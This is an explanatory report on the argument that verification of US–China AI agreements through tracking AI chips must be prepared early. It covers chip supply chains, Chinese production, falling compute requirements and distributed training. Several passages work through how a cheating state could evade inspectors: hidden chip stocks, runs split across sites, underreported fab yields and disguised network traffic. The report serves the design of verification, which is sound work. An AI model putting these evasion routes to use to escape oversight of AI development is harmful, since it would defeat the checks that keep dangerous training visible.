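# The closing-window argument for compute-based AI verification

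## What is the closing-window argument?

The closing-window argument is that preparations for verifying an arms control agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) should begin before any agreement exists. Rival states that want to limit AI could check on each other by tracking the specialised chips that AI systems run on. Proponents want to start early because this method takes years to prepare and they expect it to work for only a limited number of years.

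Suppose the United States and China both conclude that a certain kind of AI system is too dangerous to build, and both promise not to build it. Each could gain a large lead by secretly breaking the promise, and each knows that the other could too. Nuclear weapons pose the same problem, but a bomb test can reveal cheating, and AI training has no equivalent. A data centre training a forbidden system uses the same hardware as one training a harmless system, and differs at most in its code and data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described rivals who would all prefer more caution, or even to leave a dangerous type of model unbuilt, but cannot tell whether the others are holding back. The remedy is verification, the arms-control term for checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised, without having to trust them.

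### Compute, and why verification starts there

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor specialised for AI work. This definition excludes the chips in phones, ordinary PCs and gaming computers, although gaming graphics cards are closely related to AI chips. The main difference is that AI chips can exchange data much faster. Shavit gives 900 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and 64 for one of Nvidia's gaming cards. Large models need that speed because thousands of chips work on one model at once and constantly exchange large blocks of numbers.

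AI systems use compute at two stages. During training, the developer's chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. During inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that inference for all of a model's users together generally takes many times more compute than training, but that a single copy can run on fairly little. Copies are also easy to share and possible to steal. An inspector therefore has a much better chance of catching a forbidden system during its training than of finding every computer that later runs it.

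The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 running at top speed would need over 300 years to perform that many operations, while 10,000 of them running at 40% of top speed would need about a month. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing power. For example, a thousand chips that are each four times as fast as an H100 count as 4,000 H100-equivalents.

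The EU's figure is an example of a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a law or an agreement forbids or monitors an activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that drafters can set a threshold in total FLOP or in processing speed. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 used speed, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Negotiators choose the threshold, but they can only estimate the minimum dangerous compute, the smallest amount with which anyone could build a system the agreement forbids. If the threshold is above that minimum, a state can build a forbidden system without exceeding it.

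Compute attracts treaty designers because the other ingredients of AI are hard to police. Sastry and colleagues call it detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. They call it excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. A public algorithm spreads easily, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do with talent. Finally, very few companies make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) contains nearly the same list, so by then this had become the standard case for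 compute.

All of this holds only for large amounts of compute. Nobody would notice a dozen AI chips in an office basement. The closing-window argument is largely about how long dangerous systems will continue to need large amounts of compute.

### The argument in five steps

1. Verification through compute works only while three conditions hold: few firms make AI chips, inspectors can trace the chips, and the minimum dangerous compute is too large to hide.
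2. Each of these conditions is weakening.
3. The preparation for verification takes years.
4. Some of the preparatory steps become impossible, or far harder, if governments put them off.
5. Governments and researchers should therefore start now, before an agreement exists and perhaps before either side wants one.

The small number of chipmakers matters because a factory is a convenient place to intervene. Governments with influence over these few firms can have them count the chips they make. They can also require on-chip mechanisms, which are features of the chip or its firmware that report or limit where the chip is or what it does. That influence shrinks with indigenization, in which a country replaces imported chips and chipmaking tools with its own.

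Tracing matters because inspectors can only visit sites they know about. An agreement would have to start with a baseline inventory, which is a verified record of who holds which AI chips and where. Hidden compute means AI chips that are missing from the inventory and could be used to break the agreement.

No inventory will be perfect, and the minimum dangerous compute decides how much imperfection the parties can live with. Roughly, they are safe while

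N × s × t < M

where N is the number of hidden H100-equivalents, s the FLOP per second that each delivers in practice, t the time the cheater has, and M the minimum dangerous compute in total FLOP. Take 5,000 hidden H100s at 40% of top speed. In a year they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the forbidden system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the cheater needs some 160 years. If better algorithms bring the requirement down to 10²⁶, nineteen months will do. (The sum is crude, since a real project also spends compute on experiments and failed runs.)

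Compute is also easier to hide if it doesn't all have to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer splitting a training run that needs 100,000 H100s between 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. If the split made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it, and inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites.

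The claim that some steps cannot wait rests largely on legacy chips, the AI chips that predate any built-in verification feature. Every year of production adds more of them. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post on such features, says that replacing or retrofitting the old hardware "becomes more difficult over time". Retrofit verification, which monitors installed chips through external devices, might make some of these chips verifiable. Legacy chips may also gradually become less important even if no one acts, because newer chips outclass them, as Shavit argued in 2023. That helps only if the minimum amount of compute that is dangerous does not fall just as quickly.

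The three conditions that keep the window open can fail years apart, with different consequences. Suppose China builds a competitive chip industry while a forbidden system still takes hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. The United States then has no way to force on-chip mechanisms into Chinese chips. But China could still admit inspectors to its factories in return for the same access to American ones (consent-based verification), and its biggest data centres would still be hard to hide. If instead the same few firms go on making every advanced chip, but algorithms improve so much that a thousand chips are enough, control of the factories helps very little, because the world already holds far more chips than that and any government could hide a thousand. Verification looks able to survive the loss of concentrated chipmaking, at least between states willing to let each other in, but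 not a collapse in the minimum dangerous compute. A predicted closing date therefore means little until the forecaster explains which condition fails then.

The conclusion also depends on how long preparation takes compared with how long the window stays open, which is only implicit in the five steps. If preparation takes eight years and the window closes in three, starting now is too late for the slow parts. If the window stays open for thirty years, governments can wait and see how AI develops. The argument supports starting now only if there is enough time to prepare but not much to spare.

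### How the idea developed

The parts of the argument appeared separately, in papers from 2023 and 2024. Those papers' counts of chips and factories are now out of date, but the later version of the argument draws on each paper.

Shavit's March 2023 paper proposed a technical design in which firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and developers would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and use a computer cluster that both sides trust to check that the recorded training produces those snapshots. Chip-producing countries would track each chip from factory to owner so that nobody could build up an untracked stock.

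In this design, the chance of catching a forbidden run depends on how many chips it used and whether inspectors can trace them. If the run used a share q of a country's chips and every chip involved saved a snapshot, a random sample of n chips will miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of catching a run that used 1% of the chips, inspectors need to sample about 230. For a run that used 0.01%, they need about 23,000. Chips missing from the directory cannot be sampled. Shavit conceded that customers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to modify or even locate them. This stock limits how small a training run the system can detect.

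Near the end of the paper, Shavit briefly noted that introducing hardware measures sooner would cover more chips and give engineers more rounds in which to find security holes. Shavit set no deadline and acknowledged "intense disagreement" among researchers about how long the most capable models would continue to need large-scale training.

A month later, Baker (2023) made the case for preparing in advance in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but all of them had grown out of weaker ones. An early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the rules afterwards. Baker concluded that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable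 difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed before. The preparations are a method of inspecting chips that protects secrets at an acceptable price, and an initial, incomplete verification system that states can extend quickly once the political will appears. Baker's argument would hold even if the three conditions lasted forever and the window never closed, because political will can arrive suddenly and inspection systems grow slowly.

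In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described trends that weaken compute governance. Each year, algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance and a dollar buys more operations, while advances in decentralised training could let developers split a run between smaller sites. Compute becomes "somewhat less governable" as a result. However, although the compute needed for any fixed level of ability falls, they expected the compute used for the most capable model of the day to keep rising, so a few conspicuous actors would probably still build the leading systems.

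Which of those two curves matters depends on what creates the danger. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, the frontier curve matters, and frontier training could stay visible for a long time. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help design a pathogen, the falling curve matters and the window eventually closes. An agreement that caps AI development makes the falling curve more relevant, because the cap is itself a fixed level that a cheater only has to exceed.

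Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, joined these pieces into an explicit argument. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones an international treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari called the resulting problem a "temporal constraint": the period in which "semiconductor manufacturing concentration makes hardware-level governance implementable" is getting shorter, while the critical mechanisms need years of research and development. Development would take 18 months to 4 years, an estimate Ansari took from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, and it would take 4 more years for enough chips to carry the feature. Ansari puts the total at 6 to 8 years or more, and has the window end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. Work that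 began in 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034 if all went well, which leaves "essentially no margin for delay".

Taken literally, Ansari's constraint concerns only the concentration of chipmaking. Only one of the three trends that Ansari lists as narrowing the window, the spread of manufacturing, affects that concentration. The other two, better distributed training and more efficient algorithms, affect how much compute a dangerous system needs and how easily someone can hide it. The years 2032 and 2036 are scenario boundaries, and Ansari offers no calculation for them. The constraint applies to the slowest mechanisms, whereas on-site inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable today, does not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

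In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much fuller proposal that depends on the same conditions. It is a scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives only in 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the verification scheme in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where the existing ones are, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that about 99% of the relevant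 compute sits in large data centres that states could declare to each other. The team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Plan A also has a closing window, but a more distant one. Alexander argues that agreements that work without trust become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, so the parties should get what they want from the deal within a few decades.

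Ansari makes the argument explicitly, and the Plan A team shares much of its reasoning about chips. Ansari also cites sceptics, including Milton Mueller and Sara Hooker. Mueller sees AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, which nobody could govern without controlling all of it. Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for fixed thresholds. Specialists also disagree about the preparation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates for on-chip verification between states ranging from two years to "total impossibility".

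## How concentrated are AI chips and their makers, and how long will that last?

At the end of 2026, AI chipmaking is still about as concentrated as the closing-window argument requires. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory. The exception is China, which is building its own supply chain. Its leading AI chip company, Huawei, hopes to replace Nvidia but produces less than 4% as much compute, which is still hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year.

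### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs AI chips such as the B300 and pays other firms to manufacture them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Some of Nvidia's customers also have their own chips. Google develops its chips with Broadcom, and industry analysts expect about three million of them in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Inspectors would find little to watch at the design stage, because design files are easy to copy and new designers keep appearing. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe 15 Chinese firms competing for the output of a single manufacturer. Designers matter mainly because they would have to build in any on-chip mechanism.

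A chip factory, or fab, makes chips by using lithography machines to project patterns of light onto silicon discs called wafers, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips if the fab splits each fine pattern over several exposures, but this is slower and ruins more chips. EUV machines are probably the easiest item in the supply chain to monitor, since they are the size of a bus and have one seller and a handful of buyers. Orders for them also give early warning, because a new fab takes two to four years to build. However, a count of EUV machines would miss chips made with DUV machines, which include every AI chip that China's own fabs produce.

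The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes simple chips for cars and household appliances, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's largest manufacturer, SMIC, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Intel also runs advanced fabs, but mainly for its own processors. Advanced fabs are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the wafers that leave them. But TSMC's advanced lines make phone processors as well as AI chips, so inspectors could not tell from the wafer count how many AI chips were made.

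The logic die, which does a chip's arithmetic, would often sit idle without a very fast supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking layers of ordinary working memory (DRAM). SK Hynix had about 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, as EconoTimes reported in *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the shares total 101% because of rounding). The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and CNAS attributes the decline since then to boom-and-bust cycles that bankrupted one company after another. HBM goes mostly into AI chips, so it is worth counting, and outsiders can already do so roughly. The investment bank Bernstein used South Korea's regional export statistics to estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according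 to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

In advanced packaging, a plant mounts logic dies and stacks of HBM side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Nearly every major AI chip is packaged with TSMC's method, called CoWoS. Packaging is probably the best stage for inspection, because it turns separate batches of dies and memory stacks into complete AI chips that an inspector can count and register.

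Inspectors could also check the production stages against each other. Epoch AI already does this without factory records, by estimating the supply of wafers, packaging and HBM separately and comparing each with the number of chips sold. Factory records would make the comparison much more precise. Suppose memory makers deliver eight million HBM stacks to a packaging plant, and the plant reports 900,000 finished chips with eight stacks each. That leaves 800,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips. The plant would have to show inspectors those stacks, either in stock or as scrap.

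### What China makes and what it has announced

The most reliable figures for Chinese chips are for 2025. The market research firm IDC counted about four million AI accelerator cards shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, about half of which (812,000) came from Huawei. Epoch AI's separate estimate for Huawei is 800,000.

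Not all of this was Chinese manufacturing, though. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, revealed logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled both in large quantities. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates Huawei's production for the year from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
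|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, and slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Samsung stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Half of the chips are 950PRs, and their number comes from a reported Huawei plan rather than a count. The table also shows that an inspection that counted only HBM would miss all of the 950PRs.

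SMIC's capacity is much less certain. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers aimed to go from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a year within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Chan's figures are probably monthly too, because 20,000 wafers a year would barely cover Huawei's AI chips. Even then, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

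Outsiders also have to guess at SMIC's yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. One clue is that Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. If defects are spread evenly across the wafer, yield drops exponentially with die area, so a process with a 30% yield on the larger dies would have a yield of about 48% on the smaller ones. The change therefore makes sense if SMIC's process still produces many defects.

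Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's earlier processes but remains well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its next generation of chips.

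China has grown fastest in memory. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, puts worldwide DRAM revenue for that quarter at $192.6 billion, which would give CXMT roughly 9%. Some of CXMT's growth comes from a worldwide shortage that has driven up prices. Ordinary DRAM is also much easier to make than HBM, in which Chinese firms are two generations behind and in 2026 can supply only the 240,000 chips in the table.

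China is furthest behind in lithography. Chinese companies make about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A Chinese EUV prototype has yet to produce a chip. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, one component of such a machine. The light sources in ASML's production machines put out several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the start-up's system is three to five years from mass production. The company claims that 90% of the system's parts are Chinese. The same month, Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China still depends on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews in *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026).

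Much of the other news about Chinese chips is about plans. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised a new generation every year through 2029. According to Chan, Cambricon, another designer, planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026. IDC counted 116,000 for Cambricon in 2025.

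### How long the concentration will last

Outside China, the concentration looks likely to last until about 2030. Customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity for its newest process through 2028, and a rival that broke ground today would have its first fab at the end of 2028 at the earliest. TSMC is spending $165 billion on six fabs in Arizona, which will spread production over more territory but keep it within the same company. Elon Musk has talked of building fabs too, but the owner of a new fab would still depend on ASML for EUV machines and on one of the three HBM makers for memory.

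Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei and will get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, leaving Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's compute. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would have 11 times as much memory but still only 11% of Nvidia's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses a different method and reaches a similar result. It assumes that Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, which it describes as very aggressive, and estimates that Huawei would have 2% of Nvidia's computing power.

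After 2030 the forecasts depend mostly on EUV. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. If the light source does take three to five years, it will be ready for mass production between late 2029 and late 2031, and the rest of the machine must work too. China would then need time to equip fabs and raise yields, so large-scale production with EUV before the early 2030s would be surprisingly fast. The more confident analysts of export policy think China could lack EUV machines well into the 2030s and is unlikely to catch up before about 2035, because the technology took decades to develop. Ansari's closing dates of 2032 and 2036 fall within this range. All these dates could be too late if AI takes over much of the engineering.

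Huawei also plans to get around the need for EUV by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which would fit more transistors into the same area using the machines it already has. But the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic on a much finer process in 2028.

These forecasts are about whether China can catch up with Nvidia, but a verification agreement can run into trouble long before that. An inspector needs to know how many chips there are compared with how many a forbidden project needs. At 40% of top speed, the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei may make in 2026 could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If a state had that much compute outside the agreement, it would matter little that Nvidia had made 26 times more. Huawei would still have many chips under the pessimistic forecast for 2028, since 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output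 would already be 230,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia is growing.

### Would a second supply chain defeat inspection?

American control over chips is different from inspectors' ability to count them, but the two are easy to confuse because both currently depend on the same few firms. A complete Chinese supply chain would end American control in China and in any country China chose to supply. The United States has already lost much of its control over Huawei's present output.

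Counting new chips requires that the factories be few, their locations known, and their owners willing to let inspectors in. Two countries with a few fabs, memory plants and packaging plants each could meet these requirements. *How to Catch a GPU* treats tracking new chips as a problem that governments could solve today, relying on the small number of sites. In the worst case, the parties could halt production. The paper also considers secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible for now, because they would have to be too large and complex. If the compute threshold fell far enough, smaller and simpler fabs would suffice, and someone might hide one. But such a fab would still be bigger than the hidden data centres inspectors would be looking for at that threshold, so the search for data centres would fail before the monitoring of fabs did.

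The Chinese side of such an arrangement would be harder to inspect than this suggests. Chan describes a network of manufacturers linked to Huawei, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own fabs, so inspecting SMIC's known sites would not be enough. China would also have a reason to refuse, because an honest inventory would expose smuggling. A third of the Huawei chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The United States might have to promise not to punish any smuggling the inspectors found.

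The counting would also have to be very exact. A wafer fits about 140 of the dies used in the Ascend 950. If half of them work, and each chip takes two dies and is worth half an H100, one wafer yields about 18 H100-equivalents. The stock of 5,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example would then take about 280 wafers, which is less than half a percent of one month's production if SMIC has the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2026. A fab would not need to conceal the wafers. It could report a yield of 45% when the true figure was 50%, and keep the difference. Inspectors would therefore have to see the defective dies destroyed, or follow every die to the packaging plant. They could do either with permanent access to the site, but not with an annual visit.

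With that kind of access, inspectors could probably cope with a third or fourth supply chain. They would fail if AI chips came from countries outside the agreement, or if ordinary chip factories became able to make them. EUV machines, HBM and advanced packaging set AI chips apart from the rest of the industry, but the Ascend 950PR apparently uses neither EUV machines nor HBM. SMIC makes it with DUV machines, and its memory seems closer to the kind in phones. It still needs SMIC's best process, which few fabs in the world could match. Many countries have fabs for older, simpler chips, but a cheat who relied on those chips would need far more of them for the same work, and so much electricity that the site would be conspicuous. This protection lasts only as long as the forbidden system takes a great deal of compute to build.

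## How fast does the compute needed for a dangerous AI system fall?

The training compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability probably falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Published estimates range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60, and nobody knows the starting point, which is the minimum compute needed to train a dangerous system. Any given amount of compute is also becoming easier to hide, because newer chips use less electricity for the same work and developers are getting better at splitting a training run between distant sites.

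### Better algorithms and data

Researchers usually express software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If one developer needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score this year, and another reaches it next year with 3 × 10²⁴, software has improved threefold. The reduction can come from better algorithms or better training data, some of which other AI models now generate.

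Anson Ho describes two ways to measure the rate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The first is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so the line may be based on only a handful of models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which works out to an absurd 240-million-fold improvement per year. The second is to fit a statistical model to the compute, ability and release date of many models. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and estimated an improvement of 3× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64×. But they assumed that all companies have equally good software at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false.

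Other estimates lie on both sides of that figure. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stage of training that teaches models to reason, is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The fastest estimate is 60×, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. At that rate, the required compute would halve every two months. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, and Ho lists author Aaron Scher's overall guess as 20×.

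The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better data, which a cheater could use as well as anyone. The fastest estimates include those gains, but they rely on test scores, and developers can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. A range of 3× to 10× seems reasonable for planning, though the evidence does not rule out the slowest or fastest estimates.

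Some of the savings are available only to developers who can build on an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so distillation makes progress look faster than it would be for someone starting from scratch. But if the agreement left strong models in use, a cheater could copy much of their ability with little compute, although it would need other methods to go beyond them.

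### Better chips

With better chips, a training run needs fewer chips, less electricity and less money, but the same number of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an improvement of about 1.3× a year in FLOP per dollar. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 defence of Plan A, gives a 30% annual fall in the price of a FLOP, which is an improvement of about 1.4× a year in FLOP per dollar.

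Electricity use matters more than price to anyone looking for a hidden site. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, while the B200, which came out about two years later, draws 1,000 watts and is about 2.3 times as fast. The B200 therefore does 1.6 times as much work per watt, an improvement of roughly 1.3× a year. A site that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 4.6 after three years of chips improving at that rate, but only 0.4 after three years of software improving at 3× a year.

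The two trends also affect a cheater differently once an agreement is in force. If inspectors track all new chips, a secret project can use only the old ones it hid at the start, but it can still use any newly published algorithm.

### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, the chips combine their changes to the model's weights after every step. A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. The sites can also compress what they send. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the bandwidth needed between two data centres to keep their chips busy 90% of the time while training a model with 5 billion weights. With one-second steps, the ordinary method needs 183 gigabits per second, DiLoCo needs 3, and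 a compressed version needs 0.75.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who pool chips over the internet. The companies are much further along. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

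In March, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) presented what appears to be the largest model trained over the ordinary internet. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run. About 20 participants took part, each with at least eight B200 chips. The model scored 67% on a test of general knowledge, slightly better than a model of similar size that Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a standard model for 2023 or 2024. Later internet projects have been smaller. The run described in *Agora* (2026), which ended in June, took 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, from August, has 10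 billion weights.

The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20× a year since 2020, against 5× for the largest models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would struggle to attract enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Phones and PCs would not help much either, since the Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of the world's total.

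A state that wanted to cheat would be in a better position than these volunteers, since it could put thousands of chips at each site and connect the sites with its own cables. It would still need more compute than if it used a single site. Epoch AI calculates that getting the same result would take 1.5 times as much compute with eight sites, and about six times as much with 10,000. By the same rule, the earlier example of a run split between 20 data centres would need about 80% more compute, instead of the 30% assumed there. Splitting the run would therefore make it harder to detect by looking for large buildings, but easier to detect by counting chips, because the state would need more of them.

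*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, and having internet providers look for the traffic that such training produces. However, a competent cheater might be able to disguise the traffic, and lowering the size threshold would make inspections more intrusive.

### How soon would a small site be enough?

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, about twice as much as Grok 4. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The run therefore needs about 290,000 H100s. If software improves by a factor r each year, then after t years it needs

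N = 290,000 / rᵗ

The date at which a small site would be enough depends heavily on r:

| Improvement per year | Estimate | 10,000 H100s are enough after | 1,000 H100s are enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 7 years | 12 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 18 months | 2½ years |
| 60× | MIRI | 10 months | 17 months |

A cheater with more time needs fewer chips. If the run can take a year instead of 100 days, 79,000 H100s are enough at the start, and both dates in the 3× row come 14 months sooner. Splitting the run between eight sites, with the 50% penalty, would delay the cheater by only four months.

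The starting point matters about as much as the rate. If the minimum dangerous compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, the dates are about two years earlier at 3× a year and one year earlier at 10×. If it is 10²⁸, they are later by the same amounts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The minimum also depends on which abilities the parties worry about. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more harmful one, which probably puts the minimum lower than a definition limited to direct harm would.

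### The enforcement breaking point and the choice of threshold

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. Monitoring known chips still works at a lower threshold, though it takes more work, because inspectors can monitor chips one at a time. Each reduction makes hidden sites harder to find, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out. The paper puts the breaking point for that search at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to conceal the site. That many chips can perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

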